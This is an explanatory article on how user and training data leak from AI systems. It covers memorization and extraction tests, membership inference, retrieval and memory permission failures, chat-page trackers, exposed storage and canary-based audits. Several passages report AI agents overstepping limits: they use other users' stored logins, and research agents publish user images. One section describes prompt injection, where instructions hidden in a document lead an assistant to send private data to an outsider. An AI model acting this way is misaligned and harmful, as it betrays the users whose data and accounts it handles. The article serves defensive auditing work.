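|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

The thresholds are tiny because a model almost never assigns much probability to 50 exact tokens of prose it hasn't seen. In *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text is above the threshold, but sampling each passage 100,000 times would reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word. An attacker who can control the decoding may do slightly better, since a systematic search recovered some passages that sampling would miss.

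This procedure gives no estimate of its false positive rate, because the threshold is the maximum score from one control book, and a different control might have given a different maximum. But even when Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* still scored above it. The thriller *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its passages scored above the threshold, so the method does not flag a book merely because the model trained on it.

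The researchers first had to remove famous quotations from the control books, because one famous line can push the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in Llama's training data. A person verified each quotation before it was removed.

### Is extraction overstated, or unreliable?

Cooper and colleagues designed their method to counter two opposite tendencies in recent research. Some studies report too much extraction because they count very short matches or use prompts that contain part of the answer. Cooper and colleagues place the fine-tuning study by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues in this group because it counts five-word matches. That study's prompts were plot summaries, which supply names, events and distinctive phrases. The study removed five-word runs that appeared in both the prompt and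 the output, but a model could still use the words in a summary to produce other five-word runs that match the book. Measuring how often this happens would require running the same test on books outside the training data.

Other researchers conclude that extraction is poor evidence of memorization. Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues, and John Morris and colleagues, both reported in 2025 that models can complete texts word for word without having trained on them. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates from the texts it treated as unseen. A model that completes a passage of the US Constitution, for example, has probably memorized it from one of the many other copies. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure is not evidence against calibrated results from another.

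The reply is convincing on memorization, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. Cooper and colleagues count a text as part of the training data if any close copy of it was there. That definition is right for a patient whose medical history has leaked, because the patient doesn't care which copy the model learned from. Someone who wants to prove that a company used one particular file needs more evidence, because extraction can show that the words were in the training data even if that file was not.

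### What the test depends on

The controls have to resemble the candidates in everything that affects the score except membership in the training data. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the tester makes false claims of memorization. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold is too high and the tester misses real memorization. The second error is safer, but it can be large. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text. Removing those 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

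Their controls are not a perfect match either, because all of them are newer than the candidates. Entries from 2024 are more likely to describe events and people the model had never encountered, which would make them harder to continue. The true floor for 10-token endings could therefore be somewhat above 1.84%, and the share of false positives above 24%. The gap at 50 tokens is too wide for this to matter much. Some texts have no close match. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries as controls and qualify the claim accordingly.

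The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A tester who checks 5,000 texts that were not in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, should expect to wrongly flag about five as memorized, so a list of supposedly memorized texts needs a correction for the number of texts tested.

Finally, a company can't use a score below the threshold or a failed extraction to show that its model holds nothing about a customer.

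### When the training data is secret

The developers of most commercial systems disclose neither their training data nor the probabilities that the test uses as scores, so testers have to rely on the output alone. They usually argue that when a passage is long enough and close enough to an existing text, memorization is by far the most plausible explanation.

A long exact match is evidence of memorization because a model's chance of guessing a passage falls quickly as the passage gets longer. To give a 50-token ending a probability of 0.001, a model must give its tokens an average probability of about 0.87. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculate that at most nine of the 50 tokens in such an ending can differ from the model's most likely token. Ordinary prose offers too many reasonable alternatives for a model to match someone else's wording that closely by luck. Consistent with this, the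 share of unseen passages in the Wikipedia controls that the model completed exactly fell from 58% for one-token endings to 0.02% for 50-token endings.

This is the reasoning behind the 50-token minimum in Milad Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT and the 100-word minimum in the book study by Ahmed and colleagues. The book study's evidence is also stronger because the books were in widely used training collections and the short opening prompts could not have revealed the later chapters. Ahmed and colleagues limit their claim to the passages they recovered and, except where they recovered a whole book, do not infer that the rest was in the training data.

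The argument gives no false positive rate, and length alone is not quite enough to rule out a guess. Counting to a thousand, for example, produces a long output that matches many documents. The passage also has to be distinctive, meaning that it could have continued in many other ways. Even a long, distinctive passage may have been copied from a retrieved page, so an assessor has to switch off any search tool or document store, or read the full context, before attributing the text to the model's weights.

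A private detail such as a home address will never reach 50 tokens, so a tester is better off using controls. For example, the tester can ask the same questions about people who cannot have been in the training data and compare how often the model gives the right address for each group.

### Membership inference

Extraction requires the model to produce the text, while membership inference only tests whether a given text was in the training data, based on how the model responds to it. The conformal test is one form of membership inference. Most other forms also start from the probability the model assigns to a text, which is a problem because a string of clichés gets a high probability whether or not the model has seen it.

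Researchers have tried many corrections. One divides the score by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that repetitive text gains less. Another subtracts a smaller model's score. Min-K% Prob uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that memorized text should contain few tokens with very low probability.

The strongest attacks compare models instead of texts. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains many models with the text in question and many without it, then checks which group the target model resembles. This takes a great deal of training when the target is a large model. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes an effort by Jamie Hayes and colleagues to scale LiRA to models with a billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but much less so when a model had seen each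 text only once, as is usual in practice. The texts most exposed to membership inference were not necessarily the easiest to extract.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), most attacks did little better than chance on a benchmark that drew texts inside and outside the training data from the same collection. The paper gives two possible reasons. When a model makes a single pass through a huge training set, one text may leave hardly any trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also share so many phrases that they are hard to tell apart.

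### How a date can fake success

Other benchmarks made the same attacks look strong. A popular one, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as training texts and pages about events from 2023 onward as unseen texts. This split guarantees the right labels for any model trained in between. It also lets anyone sort the pages without a model, by looking for dates and recent names.

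*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested this on WikiMIA and seven other datasets for language and image models. Its "blind" methods did not use the model under attack. Some looked for dates, while others learned which words were typical of each group. On every dataset, a blind method beat the best published attack. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, used a similar word-counting classifier on six datasets of books, papers and other texts, all assembled after the models were trained. It found strong differences between the two groups in all six.

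These results show that an attack could succeed without detecting membership, but not that any attack does. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) came closer to showing that one does. It used Wikipedia text that the developers had held out of training as the suspect set, and pages from after 2023 as the unseen set. The model had trained on neither, so a sound test should find no difference. Min-K% Prob still separated them, so it was responding to when the text was written.

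Using newer pages doesn't fix the problem by itself. WikiMIA-24 moves the dividing date forward but collects its pages in the same way, so it probably has the same flaw. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges this but still uses it as a benchmark. A difference in style can mislead in the same way as a difference in date. If a company compares its old customer letters with new ones that follow a different template, a high score for the old letters may reflect only the template. A simple precaution is to train a word-counting classifier on the two groups first. If it can tell them apart without the model, the control texts need to be matched more closely to the texts being tested.

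### Filtering out false extractions

Membership inference might also help an attacker who has sampled several endings for a private record pick the right one. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, with 1,000 passages that each appeared once in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage, generated 20 possible endings, and used eleven scoring methods to choose among them.

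Even the best combination chose the exact ending only about 51% of the time, so nearly half of the top-ranked extractions contained wrong text, and an attacker who believed one would have a made-up record. The 24% in the Wikipedia experiment were false in a different sense, because the text was correct but the model could have guessed it. The benchmark uses passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract, so the share of wrong endings may well be higher elsewhere.

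The best of the elaborate scores picked the correct ending for 51.0% of passages, barely more than the 50.8% for plain likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave each ending.

They did somewhat better at the next stage, which was to accept or reject the top-ranked ending. The best method compares an ending's probability after its true beginning with its probability alone. Its AUROC was 87.9%, against 82.6% for plain likelihood. With thresholds set to accept 5% of the wrong endings, it accepted 40.9% of the correct ones, while likelihood accepted 37.2%. If half of the endings are correct to begin with, about 89% of those the better method accepts will be correct, compared with 88% for likelihood. Either filter makes the remaining results much more trustworthy but discards around 60% of the real extractions.

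This experiment largely avoids the problem with dates because the model generated both the right and the wrong endings from the same kind of prompt. In a larger run with 15,000 passages, a word-counting classifier reached an AUROC of 64.2%, compared with 87.5% for the best method. Some difference in wording remained between the right and wrong endings, but it can't account for most of the result.

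Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the filtering test on phone numbers, using models they had fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. Plain likelihood separated correct from incorrect numbers with an AUROC of 0.906 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.913 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The method that had done best in the earlier test was slightly better on Qwen and worse on Llama. An attacker with access to token probabilities can therefore tell fairly well which numbers are correct, without any special technique.

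The same models returned 33.5% and 44.8% of the phone numbers that appeared in only one training email. These rates are far higher than Noor and colleagues found for values planted once, but they were measured without controls. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of the numbers before fine-tuning. An email can also repeat a number that appears earlier in it. Running the same prompts on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of each rate was due to fine-tuning.

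## How user data leaves an AI application

Data that people and companies supply at run time can leak without the model learning it first, whereas a phone number or book passage can be extracted from the weights only if the model learned it in training. The employee's question about an operation in March leaves readable copies in the systems it passes through, and each copy can leak. The cause is often an ordinary software fault, such as a missing permission check, and the model may contribute little.

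Each route leaves different evidence, which limits what an assessor can claim. For instance, proof that a stranger could have reached a file doesn't show that anyone copied it.

### Searches that ignore permissions

A retrieval system ranks passages by how well they match the question. It does not check whether the person asking is allowed to read them unless a developer adds that step. If an employee asks the HR chatbot what their manager earns, the best match may well be the manager's personnel file, and the model will use it to answer.

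*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured how often searches on a shared system return one tenant's documents to another, where a tenant is a separate customer or department. The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's material. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. Adding a check reduced this to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

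The rate is so high partly because every query asked for forbidden material. It also counts what the search returned, which the model does not always repeat. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a 2026 survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites another test in which the leak rate between tenants was 0.2% before the database itself enforced the permissions and zero over 1,000 queries afterward. Leak rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the queries are similar.

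It also matters when the system checks permissions. Many systems fetch the best matches first and then remove the forbidden ones. The survey cites a measurement by Namboothiri in which this approach exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries, yet Arceo and Narsing also filtered after the search and let nothing through. The two studies may have measured exposure at different points, since a forbidden passage can reach the application, and perhaps its logs, before the filter removes it. Filtering after the search also loses results the user is allowed to see. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the top five results included 100% of the available relevant passages in a store of 100 chunks but only 0.2% in a store of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled the list. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply permissions during the search.

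A check can also work as designed and enforce the wrong rule. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) describes a prototype in which a developer had left out one field. Sales agents received HR policy in response to most queries, and the permission checks detected no violation. To catch this, a tester needs an independent list of who should see what.

The best evidence of a leak through retrieval is a log that links the user, the query and the documents retrieved. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing this log with users' access rights. The answer alone may not show where a leaked detail came from. *LeakSealer* (Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier retrieval studies used the public Enron emails, so a leaked detail could have come from either the document store or the model's training data.

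### Memory and caches shared between users

Many assistants save notes about past conversations and search them later. If all users' notes are in one pool, this search has the same weakness as a search over documents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory agent that writes one scientist's methods into a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may reveal unpublished research. A cache can leak data in a simpler way. If the HR chatbot matches questions to cached answers by wording alone, the second employee to ask "How much leave do I have left?" gets the first employee's balance.

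In experiments from *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a search without access rules put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts. Designs that checked authorization first put none into 200,000 contexts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests with synthetic users, three measures each blocked this kind of leak: keeping separate stores, filtering searches by owner, and checking who owns the results.

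Data can also leak when an access check is too coarse. A service tested in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) verified which customer an agent belonged to, but not which group of agents within that customer, so an agent that had a record's identifier could read it even if it belonged to another group. After a fix on May 31, 2026, all 36 repeat attempts to read another group's data failed.

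In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent does with another user's password. They stored 763 logins from 99 simulated users in a shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved included someone else's login. But the agents rarely used these logins. A DeepSeek model used another user's account in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

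The results changed when So and colleagues removed the user's own login and presented a single login belonging to someone else as the user's record. Each of the seven agents then used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and the other person's account changed in 4 to 15 of them. Naming each login's owner in otherwise identical notes cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. So and colleagues conclude that exposure is a poor proxy for harm. Task success is also a poor proxy, since 29 runs passed the official check while using another person's account.

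However, these rates measure account misuse and provide little information about disclosure. Once a password is in the wrong user's context, a single request could make it appear in an answer, even if the agent never logs in with it. An assessor should therefore check the record of which notes entered the context as well as the accounts' login history.

### Instructions hidden in a document

Panebianco and colleagues attribute prompt injection to the poor separation between instructions and data in a model's input. An outsider can write instructions into an email, web page or shared file, and an assistant that reads it may follow them. If the assistant can also read private data and contact other systems, it may send that data to the outsider while showing the user an ordinary answer.

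Document permissions don't prevent this, because the assistant is reading files that its user is allowed to read. An assessor needs two pieces of evidence, the document that contains the instructions and the record of tool calls and network requests that shows what the assistant sent and where, because an outgoing request on its own could be a normal part of the task.

A test can overstate the risk of prompt injection. Arceo and Narsing sent 90 injection prompts, typed by the user rather than hidden in a document, to each of two versions of their system. Without a permission check, 62% of the prompts retrieved another tenant's data in one version and 80% in the other. But plain questions had retrieved such data 98–100% of the time, and the researchers attribute the injection results to normal retrieval. A tester who reported "80% injection success" would have blamed injection for a leak caused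 by the missing permission check. With the check in place, none of the 90 prompts worked, because the search no longer returned the forbidden passages.

### Third-party scripts on the chat page

Most commercial websites load scripts from other companies to count visitors, measure advertising or replay what users did. A script on a chat page can read the page's contents, including the conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, October 2026) tested the web versions of 42 chat platforms between May 6 and May 20. Twenty-five of the platforms were general-purpose services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 17 specialized in education, health or law.

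The researchers first used each platform by hand in a browser that recorded all outgoing traffic. On a general-purpose platform, they created an account, asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and moved between the two conversations. On the specialized platforms, they asked one general question and one sensitive one, for example about symptoms of anxiety. They then searched the traffic for the exact prompt and for the title the platform had generated for the conversation. They counted a match as a leak only if it went to an unrelated tracking or advertising company. This rule avoids false positives from the prompts that every platform has to send to its own servers.

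For the second stage they used VisibleV8, a modified version of the Chromium browser that logs the calls a page's scripts make to the browser. They ran separate sessions for five actions:

- submitting a prompt and then closing the browser
- submitting a prompt and then opening an earlier conversation
- deleting a conversation
- submitting a prompt and scrolling through the answer
- submitting a prompt and clicking an unrelated button

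If a leak appeared after the researchers opened an earlier conversation, but not after submission alone, the navigation must have caused it. The log also showed which script sent each request and what that script had read from the page beforehand. The researchers did this for nine of the general-purpose platforms that had leaked. They left out ChatGPT and Grok, which had removed the trackers by then, and two role-play services whose titles contain only a character's name.

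| What the platforms sent to trackers | General-purpose (25) | Specialized (17) | Total (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Prompts, word for word | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Titles, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Conversation content and email address to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The breakdown lists iAsk's main service and its companion mode separately, so the 21 entries cover 20 platforms. The general-purpose platforms sent the most requests containing conversation content to Google and Meta.

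Titles leak so often because trackers collect them as they would on an ordinary website. A shop's page title, such as "Men's Running Shoes", reveals little about the visitor, but a chat platform generates the title from the user's question. On eight of the nine platforms in the second stage, trackers read the title from the browser's standard title property. You.com put the whole prompt into the page's web address, which Google's advertising scripts received in an average of 92 requests per prompt. On two other platforms, Microsoft Clarity, a tool for replaying user sessions, read the prompt from the input box before a title existed.

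An email address lets a tracker attach a conversation to a named person. In eight of the 15 cases where one company received both the address and the conversation, Bekos and colleagues saw them linked directly, either in the same request or in requests that shared an identifier. In the other seven, the company would have to connect them another way, for example by IP address. Some platforms sent the email only as a hash, a fixed code computed from the address, but a company that already knows the address can compute the same code and match them.

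### Why network capture is not enough

Testers usually look for trackers by capturing network traffic, as Bekos and colleagues did for their main counts. The results depend on what the tester does during the capture. QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn sent the conversation title to trackers when the user opened an earlier conversation, but sent neither the title nor the prompt when the user submitted a prompt. A tester who stopped the capture after one prompt would wrongly conclude that none of the three sends this data to trackers.

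A longer capture would record those requests but could attribute them to the wrong action, because the session contains several actions close together. It also can't show how a script obtained the text, which developers need to know to choose a fix, because the outgoing request looks the same however the script got it. Vaguer titles would help against a script that reads only the title, but they wouldn't stop Clarity from reading the input box or You.com from putting the prompt in the URL.

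The earlier study *Tracking Conversations* (2026) captured traffic from 20 chatbots after a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". It found that 17 of the 20 shared information with at least one third party. This is a higher proportion than 21 of 42, but the count includes cookies, IP addresses and other identifiers as well as conversation content. Three services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the full text of the conversation. Bekos and colleagues found only titles leaving Genspark and ChatOn, and list no leak for SeaArt. The platforms may have changed between the tests, or the methods may explain the difference.

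The 42-platform study covered only one location, in the eastern United States, and the researchers accepted all tracking requests, so the results may not hold for a European user who refuses them. They searched only for exact text, in plain or web-encoded form, so they would have missed a prompt that a script had compressed or reworded. The counts are from May 2026. Besides ChatGPT and Grok, the legal service TheLawGPT fixed its tracker settings after the researchers reported the leak.

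In all 21 cases the data reached another company, though nobody has shown that the company used it. *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, from the Spanish institute IMDEA Networks, reports a related problem: Grok and Perplexity sent trackers links that could open a conversation without proper access control. In *LeakyLM*, the critic ndurner objects that the framing is more dramatic than the evidence, and quotes the researchers' concession that "we do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". The objection is fair about whether trackers read the conversations, but sending the text to a tracker is enough to count as a leak if the tracker had no right to it. Bekos and colleagues found that privacy policies mentioned page views and clicks without acknowledging that, on a chat page, this data can include parts of a conversation.

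### Open storage

Sometimes a company leaves stored data where anyone can open it. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had left a Microsoft Azure storage bucket open to the public. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the bucket held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes. Images, video and audio made up nearly all of the volume. More than 144,000 files were chat logs with prompts and answers, some of which included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. At least 26,000 archives also held conversation data and attached files. Some of the logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai.

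The company took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that malicious actors had accessed or downloaded the files, although the article's subheading calls the event a "stunning breach". The findings establish that 17.6 million files were exposed, but not that anyone stole them or that the model developers suffered a breach.

Outside researchers can see that a storage bucket is open, but they normally can't see who else has opened it, so their findings don't establish that the files are safe. The owner can check the storage service's access logs if it turned on logging before the exposure and kept the logs long enough. A report should specify whether anyone examined these logs, because "no evidence of access" means little if nobody did.

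The app Chat & Ask AI exposed users' messages through a common error in setting up Firebase, Google's platform for running mobile apps, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, and extracted a sample of about a million messages from 60,000 users. The confirmed copying therefore covers about 0.3% of the exposed messages, all of it by this researcher, who reported the problem. Others may have copied more before it was fixed.

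Open web pages cause similar exposures. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* reported that the security firm Claroc had found more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build that anyone could open without signing in. Coding agents have also published material. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) describes more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some showing customer records.

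Incident databases don't always separate exposure from later harm. After Google indexed Claude conversations that users had shared by link, OECD's *Claude AI Shared Chats Expose Sensitive Data via Google Search* (2026) classed the harm as realized because private keys and access credentials had become public. The entry describes financial harm as a possible result, so it counts the exposure itself as the harm. That rule is defensible for a privacy incident, but anyone who uses such entries to count thefts will overcount them.

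### Copies kept by companies along the way

302.ai had the chat logs because, like any router, it relayed messages between its customers and the model developers. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* calls leaks from stored copies like these "secondary leakage", because the data gets out through logs, monitoring systems or caches rather than in an answer to the wrong user.

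A stored copy can also be used in a way the customer did not expect. In September 2026, OpenAI said its research agents had posted 53 user-supplied images to outside image-hosting sites, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026). The company could confirm that the images had been published but could not trace them to individual users. The scale emerged only during a review of old logs, according to Antipov's *OpenAI не уследила за пользовательскими изображениями* (2026) on the Russian site SecurityLab.

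Customers usually have less evidence than that, because someone else holds the relevant logs. Even their own logs may be incomplete. Krebs on Security (2024) described companies whose stolen Amazon cloud credentials had given attackers access to language models. None of the companies had turned on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and answers, so they couldn't see what the attackers had done. Full logging would have let them see this, but it also creates another copy of every prompt for the company to protect.

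A customer who can't inspect a provider's storage can still test it from outside with planted data, as the security firm Dragos did in 2026. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that third parties used credentials Dragos had put into prompts.

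## Planting marked data to trace a leak

Much of the doubt about a suspected leak comes from not knowing where else the data might have been. Testers can remove most of that doubt by planting a canary, a unique, invented piece of data such as a random code or an unused password, in one place and watching for it elsewhere. Dragos put canaries in prompts, and testers also plant them in training data and customer accounts.

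Suppose a canary has 16 characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits. There are about 8 × 10²⁴ such strings, so a model that has never received this one has practically no chance of producing it. If the canary appears in the model's output, the tester can therefore rule out invented data, whereas a model could make up a plausible surname or salary. If the tester put the canary in only one document, every copy must come from that document. If the tester had also pasted it into a support ticket, either could be the source.

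A tester who finds a canary still has to determine whether the recipient was entitled to the data, by comparing where the string turned up with the permissions, contract or privacy setting that applied. The hardest question in the Dragos study is also about entitlement.

### Canaries in training data

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used canaries to measure how strongly a model memorizes its training data. They added a sentence such as "The random number is", followed by random digits, to the training data. After training, they compared the probability that the model gave this sentence with the probabilities of the same sentence containing other numbers. Sorting the numbers from most to least probable gives the planted one a rank, and from the rank comes a score called exposure:

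exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

With a six-digit code there are a million possible secrets, so the highest possible exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high if the model never saw the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
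| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from the same ranking argument as Cooper and colleagues' conformal test, with the unused codes as controls. Exposure is that test's p-value on a logarithmic scale. The tester was equally likely to plant any of the codes, so the unused ones are perfectly matched controls, and there is no need to find similar texts from after a cutoff date.

Codes that the model was not trained on have an average exposure of about 1.4, not zero. A tester who plants 1,000 codes should expect about one of them to reach an exposure of 10 by chance.

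High exposure also doesn't mean the model will output the secret, because the ranking only compares the secret with alternatives in the same format. Carlini and colleagues tested the model behind Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting text in emails. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, which means it ranked in roughly the top thousandth of the alternatives, but it was still a very unlikely suggestion.

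Computing an exact rank requires scoring every possible secret. That is feasible for a million codes but slow for the billion nine-digit ones, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated ranks by scoring a random sample and fitting a curve to the results. Either way, the tester needs the token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models.

Later researchers often measured extraction directly. Noor and colleagues, for example, counted a planted email address or phone number only if the model wrote it out. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Ashwinee Panda and colleagues argued that the usual canaries were weak tests that understated how much a model leaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, a membership test on a small Qwen model detected 4.2% of the usual canaries and 49.6% of the ones they designed. A low score may therefore reflect a poor choice of canary rather than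 a low level of leakage.

Writers and publishers could also use canaries to show that a company trained on their documents, but a single copy of a canary is unlikely to be enough. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested this approach on a model of 1.3 billion parameters in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). They could not detect whether the model had trained on medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. Longer sequences repeated 1,000 times gave an AUROC of 0.75, which is well above chance but leaves many errors. Developers who remove duplicates before training may delete such traps.

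### A test with two accounts

Canaries are easier to use on run-time data, because the tester looks for the string itself and doesn't need probabilities. To check whether an application keeps its customers' data separate, a tester plants a canary in account A and looks for it from account B.

1. From account B, ask the question that the test will use, such as "What is the access code for the Lisbon archive?", and save the answers.
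2. In account A, store a document that gives the code for this invented archive as a random string.
3. Ask the question from account A and confirm that the answer contains the string.
4. Ask it from account B in new sessions, with varied wording.
5. Delete the document and ask again from both accounts.

The first step is the control. No Lisbon archive exists yet, so any code in these answers shows the tester how often the model invents one. If the planted string appears at this stage, the tester has reused an old canary or mixed up the accounts. The third step keeps the tester from wrongly crediting the permission checks when account B gets no code only because the application has not finished indexing the document.

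The question must not contain the string, since the model could then repeat it from the question. Account B may receive an answer such as "I can't share the Lisbon archive code". The string has not leaked, but the answer confirms that the archive exists, and the document has probably reached the model. The retrieval log would show whether it did.

A match counts as a leak only if the application was supposed to keep the two accounts' data separate, because colleagues in one workspace may share documents by design. Planting a different string in each of the document store, the assistant's memory and an uploaded file also shows which of them leaked.

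One clean answer from account B means little if the leak is intermittent. If an application leaks in 0.2% of queries, a tester needs about 1,500 independent queries for a 95% chance of seeing a leak at least once. At that rate, 1,000 queries would produce no leaks about 14% of the time. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a clean run of 1,000 queries after the repair, which is encouraging, but the database's design is a better reason to trust the repair because it now blocks forbidden passages.

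### Two million baited prompts

A customer can't open an account inside an inference provider's storage, so a canary in a prompt has to send a signal from wherever it ends up. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, described such a test. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login credentials, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

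*Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the keys were real but opened empty accounts with full logging. A thief could sign in without doing any damage, and Dragos would have a record of every command. Dragos could also match each use of a key to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

The team also tried to map the companies that handled each request. An image link in the request gave Dragos the address of every system that fetched the image and the time of each fetch. Slightly malformed requests exposed more of the chain, because each router wrapped its own error message around the one it had received. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

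The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker got all of the roughly 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent during a few short windows in late October. Each key had been sent in only one request to one provider. Some were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag.

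The attackers tested some keys within hours. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they then listed storage buckets, searched for more passwords, and tried to create their own users to keep access, making tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had probably broken into both.

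Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, and a seller who switches on logging can read customers' requests. Dragos traced some of these readers to what looked like home internet connections. One reader, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in by hand, then tested several AWS keys from the same machine. One of those keys had been sent to a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

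Dragos also reported that systems at a Chinese AI lab fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models between July and October. They fetched links from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the privacy settings evidently gave little protection. They also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

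### What the use of a key proves

A person or program needs a copy of a random key to sign in with it, and each of these keys had been in one prompt. A sign-in with one of the keys is therefore strong evidence that someone read that prompt, but investigators must rule out a few other explanations before calling it theft.

The keys might have been copied from Dragos itself, but the evidence from late October makes this less likely. Someone who broke into the team's computers could have taken the whole list before any prompt was sent, and would then have had keys meant for many providers. The losses then covered every key sent to one provider in certain windows. A tester can check directly for such a theft by creating some keys and never sending them. If somebody uses one, the leak is at the tester's end.

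A router could also be the source of the leak, since it handles the same text as the provider behind it. To check, the tester can send other keys through the same router to different providers. If only the keys sent to one provider reappear, the router is probably not the source.

A harmless program might have tried the key. Some security tools look for exposed passwords and make one call to see whether a key still works, so they can warn its owner. A single such call is weak evidence of bad intent. Searching an account for more secrets and adding new users, both of which Dragos recorded, go far beyond a check.

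The key reveals very little about who used it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a visitor that took 53 canary keys from decoy servers and tried them within ten seconds. It used the name GrokBot, after xAI's chatbot, but the name was fake, and any program can send any name. In the Dragos study, one attacker's traffic sometimes carried the name of ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, though KBY Technologies notes that only a small fraction of the traffic carried any identifying name. The name may help a company recognize the same attacker again, but it would be poor evidence in an accusation.

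The theft of a zero-data-retention (ZDR) request also doesn't prove that the provider stored it. The provider has to hold the text while the model works on it, and an attacker who is copying live traffic can take it then, even if the provider deletes every prompt on time. In that case the provider has failed to secure its servers but hasn't broken its promise to delete.

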